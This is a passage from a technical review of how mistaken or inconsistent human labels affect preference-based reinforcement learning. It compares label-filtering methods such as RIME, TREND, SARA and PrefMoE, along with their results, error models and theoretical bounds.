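### Mistakes and different standards of judgement

For robot control, Yang and colleagues report the highest rates of disagreement between human labels and the task reward. They studied two datasets from Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target orientation. The labels contradict the task reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call this noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance in this task.

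Random slips alone are an unlikely explanation, because a person who could see which segment was better would have to record the opposite answer more often than not. A simpler possibility is that many pairs are close. If two segments show similar attempts to turn the pen, the task reward may rank them by differences that a viewer can't see, and agreement would be near 50%. A person guessing at random on 100 comparisons would contradict the task reward on 40 to 60 of them about 95% of the time. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that non-experts may not recognize similar segments, which makes the error rate depend on the pair.

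The labels may also consistently follow a different criterion from the reward function they are compared with. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines a label as agreeing with a reward function when the preferred trajectory has the higher return under that function. A label can therefore contradict one function and agree with another, or with the same function after discounting. For example, a person who cares only about where the pen ends up would often contradict a reward function that counts every step, without making any mistakes.

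Policies trained on the Adroit labels offer some support for this. FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on the dataset with 60% contradictions and 89.0 on the one with 55%. On the same datasets, DPPO, an older method, scored 76.3 and 75.1 respectively, while LiRE scored only 4.5 and 14.4. Labels that were mostly reversed should not have produced the higher scores. But methods that learn from recorded behaviour tend to stay close to it, and can do well with a wrong reward if the recordings are good. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for running their main tests on other data. Training on the same labels with every answer reversed would help distinguish the two explanations.

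Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but if the person labeling applies a different standard from the task reward, more labels teach the reward model that standard more precisely. The final return, which researchers compute from the task reward, may then fall even as the agent gets closer to what the person wanted. People with different standards can also disagree without making mistakes, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that even experienced content moderators disagree substantially about the same material.

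Asking the same person about the same pair twice gives a rough estimate of how often they make random mistakes. If they reverse their answer on 10% of repeated pairs, and their mistakes are independent, they make one on about 5% of questions. That rate is far too low to explain labels that contradict the task reward 60% of the time.

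## Methods that filter or correct wrong labels

Suppose a reward model gives one segment a 99% chance of winning a comparison, but the label favours the other. If 10% of labels are wrong, the model ranks 99% of pairs correctly, and their errors are independent, the label is wrong in about 92% of such disagreements. If the model ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, that figure falls to 31%. A label that contradicts the model is therefore probably wrong only when the model is already more accurate than the labels it learns from.

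Early in training, before a network starts to memorize wrong labels, it can assign them low probabilities. Several methods use these low probabilities to find wrong labels during this period.

### How RIME filters labels

*RIME*, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, adds such a filter to PEBBLE. It measures surprise as the KL divergence between the label and the model's prediction. When the label picks a winner, this divergence equals the label's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that winner.

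Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, correct labels have divergences of at most 0.1 and wrong labels at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. At $\rho = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the two ranges meet. So the guarantee holds only if the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly, which is a strong condition.

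In practice, RIME sets the threshold for keeping a label at

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t s,$$

where $\rho$ is now the largest divergence among the labels used in the last update and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is lenient at first. A second threshold, $\tau_{\text{upper}} = 3\ln 10 \approx 6.91$, marks labels to which the model gives a probability below 0.1%. An update of the reward model then has four steps.

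1. RIME computes the divergence of every stored label.
2. It keeps the labels below $\tau_{\text{lower}}$ and reverses those above $\tau_{\text{upper}}$.
3. It leaves out the labels in between.
4. It trains the model on the kept and reversed labels with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The original labels stay in storage, so a label that RIME leaves out now can return in a later update.

In Walker-walk with 30% errors, $\tau_{\text{lower}}$ settled at 0.972. The table shows how the filter processes one correct and one wrong label for the same pair at that threshold.

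| Model's probability for the better segment | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Divergence 1.61, left out | Divergence 0.22, kept |
| 0.5 | Divergence 0.69, kept | Divergence 0.69, kept |
| 0.9 | Divergence 0.11, kept | Divergence 2.30, left out |
| 0.9995 | Divergence 0.0005, kept | Divergence 7.60, reversed |

When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the filter prevents substantial damage, because the wrong label would have pushed the prediction down with a strength of 0.9. Reversing a wrong label at 0.9995 adds little by comparison, because the reversed label agrees with the model and pushes with a strength of only 0.0005. At 0.5, the filter can't distinguish the two labels. At 0.2, it keeps the wrong label and removes the correct one, which would have fixed the model's mistake.

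In the robot-arm task Button-press, the threshold settled even lower, at 0.711. At that value, RIME leaves out any label the model gives a probability below 49%, which is almost every label that contradicts the model's ranking.

### The warm start

A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions needs those predictions to be reasonable from the start. PEBBLE's reward model starts with random weights, so RIME instead first trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward that the agent receives before any labelling. RIME subtracts the average novelty reward, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to between −1 and 1, the range of the reward model's output. After this phase, RIME keeps both the critic and the policy, whereas PEBBLE keeps only the policy.

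The warm start trains the model on novelty, which doesn't teach it which segments the teacher will prefer, but it still seems to help. In Walker-walk with 30% errors and 1,000 comparisons, PEBBLE reached an average return of 431. Adding only the warm start raised this to 483, adding only the two thresholds raised it to 457, and the full RIME method reached 741. In Button-press, the thresholds alone raised success from 22% to 65%, and adding the warm start raised it to 80%. These averages come from five runs with widely varying results, but the lower threshold and the warm start clearly work better together in the walker task.

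### RIME's results with uniform errors

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the mistaken teacher at five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs each. They allowed more comparisons at higher error rates. For the walker, they allowed 500 at error rates below 20% and 1,000 at 20% or above. The table shows averages over the error rates, using returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the others.

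| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 692 | 211 | 584 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 | 341 | 424 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk | 209 | 126 | 153 | 416 |
| Button-press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 86% |
| Sweep-into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 42% |

RIME did better than PEBBLE in every task except Cheetah-run, where the two were equal. SURF and RUNE did worse than PEBBLE in every task. SURF uses its own predictions as labels, which can multiply the effect of a mistake.

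Adaptive denoising training (ADT), a simpler filter than RIME, recovered much of RIME's gain. It leaves out the labels with the largest losses, gradually increasing the share left out to at most 30% of labels. When 30% of the labels were wrong, ADT raised PEBBLE's return in Quadruped-walk from 125 to 295, about the same as RIME's 301, and its success rate in Button-press from 22% to 74%. It did worse than RIME in Walker-walk and Hammer. ADT's 30% limit also matched the true error rate, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

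Even when errors are uniform, RIME's return can drop sharply at high error rates. In Walker-walk with 1,000 comparisons, it fell from 498 at a 40% error rate to 164 at 45%. Using 10,000 comparisons raised these returns only to 555 and 313.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student compared 100 pairs for RIME and 100 for PEBBLE, without knowing which pair came from which method. Their labels contradicted a hand-written backflip reward almost 40% of the time. RIME still clearly outperformed PEBBLE, and the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row.

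This result would be very unlikely if the errors were uniform. If 40% of labels are flipped at random, 100 close comparisons contain about as much information as four correctly labeled ones. The students probably made most of their errors on pairs where the answer mattered little, or based some of their labels on a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip.

### Three reward models and a few demonstrations

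RIME can't detect a wrong label that its model has already memorized, because a memorized label has a small loss. To address this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models with different starting weights and different orderings of the data. Each model picks the 60% of labels in a batch with the smallest losses and passes them to the next model in a ring. A wrong label that one model has memorized may still have a large loss in another.

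In the Hammer task with 40% wrong labels, this exchange worked better than letting each model train on the labels it selected itself, although self-selection still beat PEBBLE. About 80% of the selected labels were correct. If 60 of 100 labels were correct, TREND would keep 60 labels, of which 48 would be correct and 12 wrong.

TREND also uses expert demonstrations: one for Button-press, two for opening a drawer and three for Hammer. The policy imitates them before any labelling, which replaces PEBBLE's novelty phase. During later training, the demonstrations make up between a quarter and a half of each batch, and an extra loss keeps the policy close to the expert's actions. This gives the policy guidance that label errors can't affect.

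With 40% of the labels wrong, TREND reached success rates of about 80% or more in all three tasks. In Button-press, PEBBLE failed completely, while TREND's three models reached about 40% without a demonstration and about 90% with one. Adding the same demonstrations to PEBBLE or RIME didn't match TREND, so the exchange of labels also helps. But at this error rate, more than half of TREND's success in Button-press depends on a demonstration, which isn't available if nobody can perform the task.

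### Similarity to preferred behaviour

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues for fixed datasets, puts the winner of each comparison in a preferred set and the loser in a non-preferred set, without trying to identify wrong labels. Ties go in both sets. One network turns each segment into a vector. SARA then splits each set randomly in half, and a second network combines the vectors in each half into one. Training pulls the vectors for the two halves of the same set together and pushes those for preferred and non-preferred halves apart. SARA draws new halves in every pass through the data, so it can't rely on any particular pairing.

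After training, SARA combines all the preferred segments into one vector, $z_p^*$. The reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector $z_t$ for the agent's behaviour so far:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*).$$

A mislabelled segment has little influence if it resembles few others in the preferred set. Rajaram and colleagues tested this explanation by training the network on individual segments instead of sets and then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. With 10% of labels flipped, the normalized return on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 84 to 65.

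SARA gives up some accuracy for this stability because it ignores which segment each one was compared with. A mediocre segment counts as preferred if it was chosen over a terrible one, and a good segment counts as non-preferred if an excellent one was chosen over it. On another hopping dataset, DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model, scored 108 with the original labels, compared with 80 for SARA. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPPO scored 29 and SARA scored 85.

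Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA scored on average 5.5 points higher than a transformer reward model trained with the usual loss, and 4.9 points higher than the same model with ADT. ADT therefore added only 0.6 points on average, much less than in the tests with PEBBLE. The published significance tests overstate the certainty of SARA's advantage because they treat all 24 combinations as independent, although each dataset appears four times.

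### Several reward models for conflicting labels

Some surprising labels reflect a different standard of judgement. If most people reward speed and a minority rewards smooth movement, a filter trained mainly on the majority's labels may leave out or reverse the minority's. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, keep such labels and fit four reward models, called experts, to them. The experts share the layers that process states and actions separately, but each combines the two in its own way. Another small network looks at the whole segment $\sigma$ and gives each expert $k$ a weight $g_k(\sigma)$. The reward at step $t$ is the weighted average

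$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma).$$

The weights add up to 1, and an extra term in the loss discourages the network from using only one expert.

Yuan and colleagues used crowdsourced labels for simulated walking and navigation, and a separate set of labels for robot-arm tasks. PrefMoE had the highest average score in all three areas, ahead of a version of RIME adapted to fixed datasets, but no method was best on every task. The adapted RIME used a simpler network that scores each step separately, so its lower scores can't be attributed to its filtering alone.

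PrefMoE can't fully represent disagreement between people because its weights depend on the segment and not on who labelled it. When two people disagree about the same pair, it makes a single prediction somewhere between their labels. It can learn that smoothness matters more in some kinds of movement than in others, but not that it matters more to some people than to others.

### Errors that depend on the segments

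The tests of RIME and SARA, and TREND's main tests, flipped labels at random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) instead made the chance of an error depend on the two segments being compared. They kept RIME's tasks and budgets, ran each setting five times and varied the overall share of wrong labels from 10% to 40%. Like the other studies in this section, theirs added no irrelevant features to the observations.

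They defined several kinds of feature-dependent label error.

- Similarity errors fall on pairs of similar segments. The error probability decreases with distance, for instance as $\min(1, 1/D)$, where $D$ is the squared distance between the segments. The distance uses either the raw numbers or a compressed version from an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarize its input.
- Magnitude errors depend on a difference in the size of chosen features, such as the torques at the joints. If $\Delta$ is the difference in average size, the error probability is the logistic function of $\log(1+|\Delta|)\,\text{sign}(\Delta)$. This gives 0.8 for $\Delta = 3$ but 0.2 if the segments swap places, although the general definition assumes that order doesn't matter.
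- Uncertainty errors fall on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the closest totals. At an error rate of 40%, the teacher mislabels the 40% of pairs about which the model is least sure.
- Mixed errors fall on pairs with a high value of $\alpha\,s_f + (1-\alpha)\,s_u$, where $s_f$ measures similarity or magnitude and $s_u$ measures the model's uncertainty.

One attack on RIME mislabels the pairs whose wrong labels have the smallest divergence. It requires knowing the true labels, so no real teacher would make exactly these errors.

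The table gives RIME's final returns at an error rate of 40%. The last three tasks come from Meta-world, a set of robot-arm tasks in which returns can exceed 1,000.

| Kind of error | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk | Sweep-into | Hammer | Button-press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 309 | 102 | 220 | 972 | 1,238 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 360 | 270 | 89 | 404 | 732 | 548 |
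| Magnitude | 271 | 114 | 107 | 1,792 | 2,755 | 2,907 |
| Uncertainty | 113 | 2 | 120 | 37 | 451 | 68 |
| Similarity and uncertainty | 170 | 0 | 91 | 170 | 754 | 362 |
| Attack on RIME | 217 | 26 | 79 | 40 | 444 | 398 |

Uncertainty errors did the most consistent damage. They reduced RIME's return from 309 to 2 in Cheetah-run and from 1,238 to 68 in Button-press. Magnitude errors did less damage than uniform errors in all three robot-arm tasks, perhaps because they follow a simple pattern that contradicts the other labels. In the walker task, even the attack on RIME did less damage than uniform errors.

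The walker results need caution, though. With 30% uniform errors and 1,000 comparisons, Li and colleagues measured a return of 363 for RIME, about half the 741 in the original RIME experiments. The eight kinds of structured error they tested gave returns between 267 and 663, so several look milder than uniform errors only because the return under uniform errors was so low.

Structured errors did more harm at low error rates than the 40% results suggest. At a 10% error rate, RIME's average return was lower with structured errors than with uniform errors in 35 of 39 comparisons across the six tasks. These results may exaggerate the harm from the mixture of magnitude and uncertainty, because Li and colleagues picked its $\alpha$ separately for each task and error rate after trying several values.

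### RIME against methods without a filter

Methods without a filter still learned something from labels with the same kind of error, so useless labels alone don't explain RIME's collapse in Cheetah-run. The table shows final returns at an error rate of 40%.

| Kind of error | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
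| Similarity (autoencoder) | 212 | 239 | 323 | 75 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Similarity (raw distance) and uncertainty | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

The mislabelled pairs varied across methods because each method used its own reward model to determine which pairs were uncertain, but the contrast is too large to explain by chance.

Li and colleagues state that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of Cheetah-run cases, 63% of Walker-walk cases and 56% of Quadruped-walk cases. The final returns in their tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%. If the four methods were equally good, each would miss first place in 75% of cases. By final return, RIME did worse than that only in Cheetah-run, the locomotion task in which it had also failed to improve on PEBBLE with uniform errors, and it was the best method in most Quadruped-walk cases.

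### Why surprise fails as a signal

Suppose a teacher labels 100 pairs and gets 40 wrong. If the errors are uniform and the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.8 in every pair, the wrong labels have a divergence of 1.61 from the model's predictions and the correct labels have a divergence of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.972, RIME removes all 40 wrong labels and keeps all 60 correct ones.

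If the 40 errors fall on pairs for which the model gives each segment a probability of about 0.5, their divergence is only 0.69, so the filter keeps them all. Each error also affects training with a strength of 0.5, while correct labels on the other pairs have less effect because they mostly confirm what the model already predicts.

Once this training has lowered the better segment's probability to 0.3, a correct label on a similar pair has a divergence of 1.20, so RIME leaves it out and the label can't correct the error. PEBBLE would train on that label, which would push the prediction back up with a strength of 0.7. This would explain why PEBBLE kept a return of 188 while RIME's fell to 2, although Li and colleagues didn't measure which labels RIME kept.

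Surprise helps identify wrong labels when label errors are independent of the model's errors. Uncertainty errors violate this assumption because the labels are wrong exactly where the model has no confident prediction to compare them with. Averaging over similar pairs doesn't help either if all of those pairs have wrong labels.

Similarity errors can be less harmful because two similar segments often have almost the same true reward, so reversing their order has little effect. But in some tasks, small differences matter a lot. In Hammer, a 10% rate of similarity errors cut RIME's return from 4,058 to 1,378, possibly because two nearly identical arm movements can differ in whether the hammer hits its target.

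These errors might do less damage to SARA. Mislabelling two nearly identical segments swaps them between the preferred and non-preferred sets, which hardly changes either set. Nobody has tested SARA with such errors. Li and colleagues left out TREND because its code wasn't public.

### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model can label the pairs instead of a person. Li and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL two images and a description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They discarded "unsure" answers. To test whether it mattered which pairs were mislabeled, they also trained agents on labels with the same error rate but with the errors spread evenly across all pairs.

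| Task and model size (billion parameters) | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In CartPole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The agent learned from the smallest model's labels even though almost half of them were wrong, but it failed completely when errors at the same rate were spread uniformly across image pairs. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. Its labels for clearly different images were accurate enough for the agent to learn from.

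This is the only large difference in the model's favour. With the 32-billion-parameter model, uniform errors gave a better result, and in Soccer no agent solved the task. Results for each of the two larger models come from a single run, so the ranking of model sizes isn't reliable. Some Soccer errors were also unrelated to similarity. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view.

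Huang and colleagues had more success with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash on a drawer-opening task. Of these labels, 36.4% were wrong, and an agent trained on them directly succeeded about 20% of the time. One demonstration raised this to about 40%, and TREND reached about 90%. In Hammer and Button-press, where error rates were as high as 50%, every method performed poorly. Newer vision-language models may make fewer mistakes, so these error rates may not be typical of current ones.

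### Leaving out the pairs most likely to be wrong

If the designer knows where a teacher's errors fall, the learner can leave those pairs out of training without relying on surprise to find them. Li and colleagues tried this in Walker-walk with similarity errors. They left out the most similar pairs, in a share equal to the true error rate, and trained RIME on the rest. This consistently improved on ordinary RIME. When they treated the error rate as unknown and always left out half of the pairs, the method still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%.

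The method requires knowing what kind of mistakes the teacher makes, which a designer usually has to guess. For similarity errors, the teacher may be able to help by declaring a tie. In B-Pref's tests, a teacher who declared ties was more useful than the perfect teacher on harder tasks, though Li and colleagues left ties out of their own tests, reasoning that ties give the reward model no additional signal for telling segments apart.

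## How budget, label errors and irrelevant features combine

A designer who can't remove irrelevant features or prevent wrong labels can still collect more comparisons. In Cheetah-run, when nine tenths of the observation was irrelevant, extra comparisons helped much less than the linear theory would suggest.

### A hundred times as many comparisons

Muslimani and colleagues trained PEBBLE and R2N at seven budgets, with a perfect teacher and 154 random numbers in the observation. The table gives final returns over five runs, plus or minus one standard error.

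| Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 176 ± 28 | 373 ± 30 |
| 200 | 187 ± 20 | 499 ± 18 |
| 400 | 228 ± 16 | 380 ± 30 |
| 1,000 | 238 ± 24 | 385 ± 13 |
| 2,000 | 267 ± 23 | 415 ± 18 |
| 4,000 | 263 ± 10 | 434 ± 27 |
| 10,000 | 277 ± 22 | 416 ± 16 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 raised PEBBLE's return by 57% and R2N's by 12%. R2N's gain of 43 points is 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. PEBBLE with 10,000 comparisons still did worse than R2N with 100.

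In the linear theory, prediction error scales with $d/n$, the ratio of features to comparisons, so ten times the comparisons should offset ten times the features. The ratio is 0.017 both for 17 features with 1,000 comparisons and for 171 features with 10,000, but PEBBLE's return was 765 with 17 features and 277 with 171. The theory doesn't predict return from prediction error, but a gap this large suggests that something other than the number of labels limited the agent's return.

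R2N's return of 499 with 200 comparisons is hard to explain, and Muslimani and colleagues don't suggest a reason. It is almost five standard errors above the average for the other six budgets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though we picked the highest of seven results. The area under the learning curve was nearly the same with 200 comparisons (47,563) as with 10,000 (46,705), so the advantage must have appeared late in training. More runs at this budget would show whether the peak is real.

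### Why more comparisons helped so little

The main reason is probably the random numbers that reach the policy, because more labels improve only the reward model. The version of R2N that prunes only the actor and critic reached a return of 327 with 1,000 comparisons, more than PEBBLE reached with 10,000, although the difference is only 1.8 standard errors. Returns also level off at about 270 for PEBBLE and 410 for R2N, which would make sense if the limit depended on how much the random numbers interfere with the policy networks.

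A weak policy also produces less useful clips. An agent with a return of 277 earns about 0.28 per step, out of a possible 1, so most of its clips show slow running. Comparing more of them gives the reward model little information about fast running. With a budget of 10,000, the learner compares 100 pairs per round, which contain 10,000 time steps, but the agent takes only 5,000 new steps between rounds. Much of the behaviour the teacher sees must therefore be older or already judged.

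Probably the random numbers slow the policy's progress, and its slow running then limits what the reward model can learn. Weak early clips can't be the whole explanation, because PEBBLE also started with them in the task without random numbers and still reached 765.

Ending reward training at step 500,000 could have a similar effect. An agent that learns slowly may not run well until after that point. The agent without random numbers faced the same cutoff, so the cutoff matters only if something else has already slowed learning.

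The budget also changes how much training the reward model gets. Muslimani and colleagues list 50 passes through the labels per round, in batches of 128. If every pass runs in full, a budget of 100 leads to 5,000 weight updates and a budget of 10,000 leads to about 200,000. The extra updates give the reward model more opportunity to fit chance patterns in the early labels, which could cancel some of the benefit of the later labels.

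The gain from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons is also uncertain because each budget had only five runs. A 95% interval for PEBBLE's gain is about −37 to 114 points. Even a gain of 114 would leave its return near 350, so the small number of runs can't explain why it falls short of 765.

### Multiplying the costs

Random label flips raise the number of comparisons needed by a factor of $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ when preferences are close. In the linear theory, we can multiply this by the cost of irrelevant features. With 17 relevant features out of 171 and 20% of labels flipped, a learner that ignores sparsity needs

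$$\frac{171}{17} \times \frac{1}{(1-0.4)^2} \approx 28$$

times as many comparisons as one with correct labels and only the relevant features. A learner that makes the best use of sparsity replaces the first factor with $\log(171/17) \approx 2.3$, for a total of about 6. These figures ignore the constants in the rates.

| Labels flipped | Relevant features known | Sparsity used, relevant features unknown | Sparsity ignored |
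|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 6.4 | 28 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 14 | 63 |
| 40% | 25 | 58 | 251 |

For a learner that ignores sparsity, 10,000 comparisons with 20% of labels flipped are about as useful as 360 with correct labels and no irrelevant features. In this example, identifying the relevant features would save this learner more comparisons than eliminating the label errors would, unless the teacher flips more than 34% of labels. For a learner that uses sparsity, the threshold is 17%.

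Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound that combines the two costs in this way. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

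To keep this bound constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $d/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, which is the product used in the table's last column.

The bound relies on a corrected loss. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $\ell'$ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell - \epsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Suppose the model gives the better option a probability of 0.9, and the teacher flips 20% of labels. The corrected loss is then −0.63 for a correct label and 3.03 for a wrong one. The average over 80% correct and 20% wrong labels is 0.105, which equals the ordinary loss of a correct label. The correction therefore removes the bias, but it widens the gap between the losses for correct and wrong labels from 2.2 to 3.7, so the learner needs more comparisons to average out the extra variation.

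Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows the flip rate, that the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and that the data cover those features well. Their result is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that every method's error must scale with the full product.

It is less certain that these effects multiply when the learner uses sparsity. The upper bounds of Yao and colleagues require strong log-concavity, which means that the loss keeps curving upward as the score difference changes. If the learner's preference formula includes a 20% flip rate, this condition holds only when every preference probability before flips is between one third and two thirds, so the proof doesn't cover clearer preferences.

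The factor of 28 is also too low when preferences are clear, because flipped labels then destroy a larger share of the information. If every pair had a 95% preference, flipping 20% of the labels would by itself multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 10, and the combined factor would be just over 100.

### How irrelevant features can hide wrong labels

Multiplying the effects assumes that irrelevant features don't make label errors harder to handle. This assumption may fail for filters such as RIME. The argument below is an inference from linear models, and no experiment has tested it directly.

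RIME removes labels that differ sharply from the reward model's predictions, and irrelevant features make those predictions less reliable. Suppose a teacher prefers the better of two segments 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2, and then flips 20% of the labels. A model fitted to many such labels gives the better segment a probability of about 73%, which reduces the score difference to 0.99. *ROPO* (2024) proves that flips shift the preferences learned by DPO in the same way.

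With 1,000 comparisons, the large-sample formula for logistic regression gives the error in this score difference a standard deviation of at least 0.26 for 17 features and 0.83 for 171. At the threshold of 0.972 that RIME reached in Walker-walk, the filter keeps any label that the model considers at least 38% likely. It therefore keeps about 3% of the labels that mark the worse segment as better when there are 17 features, and about 28% when there are 171. With 171 features, it also removes about 4% of the labels that mark the better segment as better.

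These figures apply to new labels. Once the model has trained on a wrong label, that label becomes less surprising, and irrelevant features strengthen this effect. Ordinary linear regression shows why. If $e$ is the error on an example when the model trains without it, the error after including it is

$$e_{\text{train}} = (1-h)\,e,$$

where $h$ measures how strongly the example influences its own prediction. The average of $h$ over all examples is $d/n$. With 200 comparisons, a typical example therefore keeps more than 90% of its error if there are 17 features, but only about 15% if there are 171. With 1,000 comparisons and 171 features, it keeps 83%.

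The random numbers let the model memorize wrong labels because they give every pair a nearly unique pattern. The model can use that pattern to fit one wrong label without changing its predictions for other pairs much. A neural network can fit more complicated patterns than a linear model, so it may need fewer irrelevant inputs to memorize wrong labels.

RIME can check a new label before training on it, which gives some protection. But the first labels arrive when the reward model has learned only from novelty, and the filter is deliberately lenient at that stage. If a wrong label gets through, the model can fit it more closely with every update, making the error harder to detect. A possible safeguard is to split the labels into two halves, train a model on each, and use each model to check the other half. Neither model would check a label it had memorized, but each would have half as many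 labels, which doubles $d/n$.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest experimental evidence in its test of uncertainty errors. At an error rate of 30% in Cheetah-run, RIME's return was 182 with uncertainty errors and 473 with uniform errors. But the experiment did not add irrelevant features that could have made the wrong labels less surprising.

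### Teacher errors that depend on an irrelevant feature

Label errors can also make an irrelevant feature useful for predicting the labels, even if it has no connection with the true reward. Suppose that only tidiness matters in the toy room, and that the tidier clip is also the quieter one in exactly half of the pairs. Noise distracts the labeler, who picks the wrong clip 10% of the time when the tidier clip is quieter and 40% of the time when it is noisier, for an overall error rate of 25%.

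Let each feature's difference between the clips be +1 or −1, and let $w_T$ and $w_S$ be the reward model's weights on tidiness and silence. The person picks the tidier clip 90% of the time when it is quieter and 60% of the time when it is noisier. With unlimited labels, the fitted weights satisfy

$$w_T + w_S = \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20, \qquad w_T - w_S = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41.$$

This gives $w_T = 1.30$ and $w_S = 0.90$, although silence has no weight in the true reward. More comparisons make the estimate of this wrong weight more precise, as the approximate standard errors in the table show.

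| Comparisons | Weight on silence, errors depend on silence | Weight on silence, 25% uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 ± 0.28 | 0 ± 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0 ± 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.02 |

This reward model ranks the tidier clip first in every pair because its weight on tidiness (1.30) is larger than its weight on silence (0.90). Its accuracy would be 100% even on a test set with no label errors. But if the robot raises silence by 2 and lowers tidiness by 1, for instance by driving the children out, the predicted reward rises by 0.49.

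A filter can make this bias worse. When the tidier clip is noisier, the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.4. The label's divergence is then 0.92, so RIME keeps it at a threshold of 0.972. When the tidier clip is quieter, a wrong label has a divergence of 2.30, and RIME removes it. This makes silence look more important in the remaining labels. If retraining raises the model's probability for clips that are both tidier and quieter from 0.9 to 0.99, while the other probability stays at 0.6, the weight on silence grows from 69% to 84% of the weight on tidiness. RIME reached a stricter threshold of 0.711 in Button-press, which would remove both kinds of wrong label.

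The learner can't detect the mistake from the labels alone, because a person who cared about silence could give the same answers with the same probabilities. The learner needs other information, such as a statement that silence doesn't matter or labels from someone who watched the clips with the sound off. R2N's pruning wouldn't help, since it keeps connections to inputs that consistently predict the labels.

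The errors based on joint torque in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* don't produce the same bias as this example, though they seem similar. In the published formula, the error probability is high when the first segment has the larger torque, whichever segment is better. If each segment is equally likely to be the better one, the flipped labels favour high and low torque equally often. Testing for this bias would require errors that consistently favour either high or low torque.

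### Which combinations researchers have tested

Most experiments vary one or two of the three factors. The table lists those that come closest to testing a combination.

| Experiment | Irrelevant features | Label errors | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and colleagues, Cheetah-run and Walker-walk | Noise fraction varied up to 95% | None | Varied |
| Yao and colleagues, synthetic data | Share of relevant features varied | Bradley-Terry choices, no added flips | Varied |
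| Tien and colleagues, Reacher | Present | Perfect or stochastic teacher | 7,140 or 52,326 |
| Tien and colleagues, Feeding | Present or removed | Perfect or stochastic teacher | Not varied |
| Yang and colleagues, quadruped | None added | Flip rate varied up to about 50% | Varied separately |
| *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* | None added | Kind and rate varied | Fixed for each task |

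Muslimani and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of how budget and irrelevant features combine. Besides the series at 90%, they varied the budget at noise fractions of 20%, 50% and 95%, and repeated the tests in Walker-walk. R2N was generally more robust than PEBBLE in both tasks.

The Feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues is the only one in the table that varies both irrelevant features and label errors. They report that the two compound, with a large loss in performance when both were present. The policy also moved furthest from the training data in that case.

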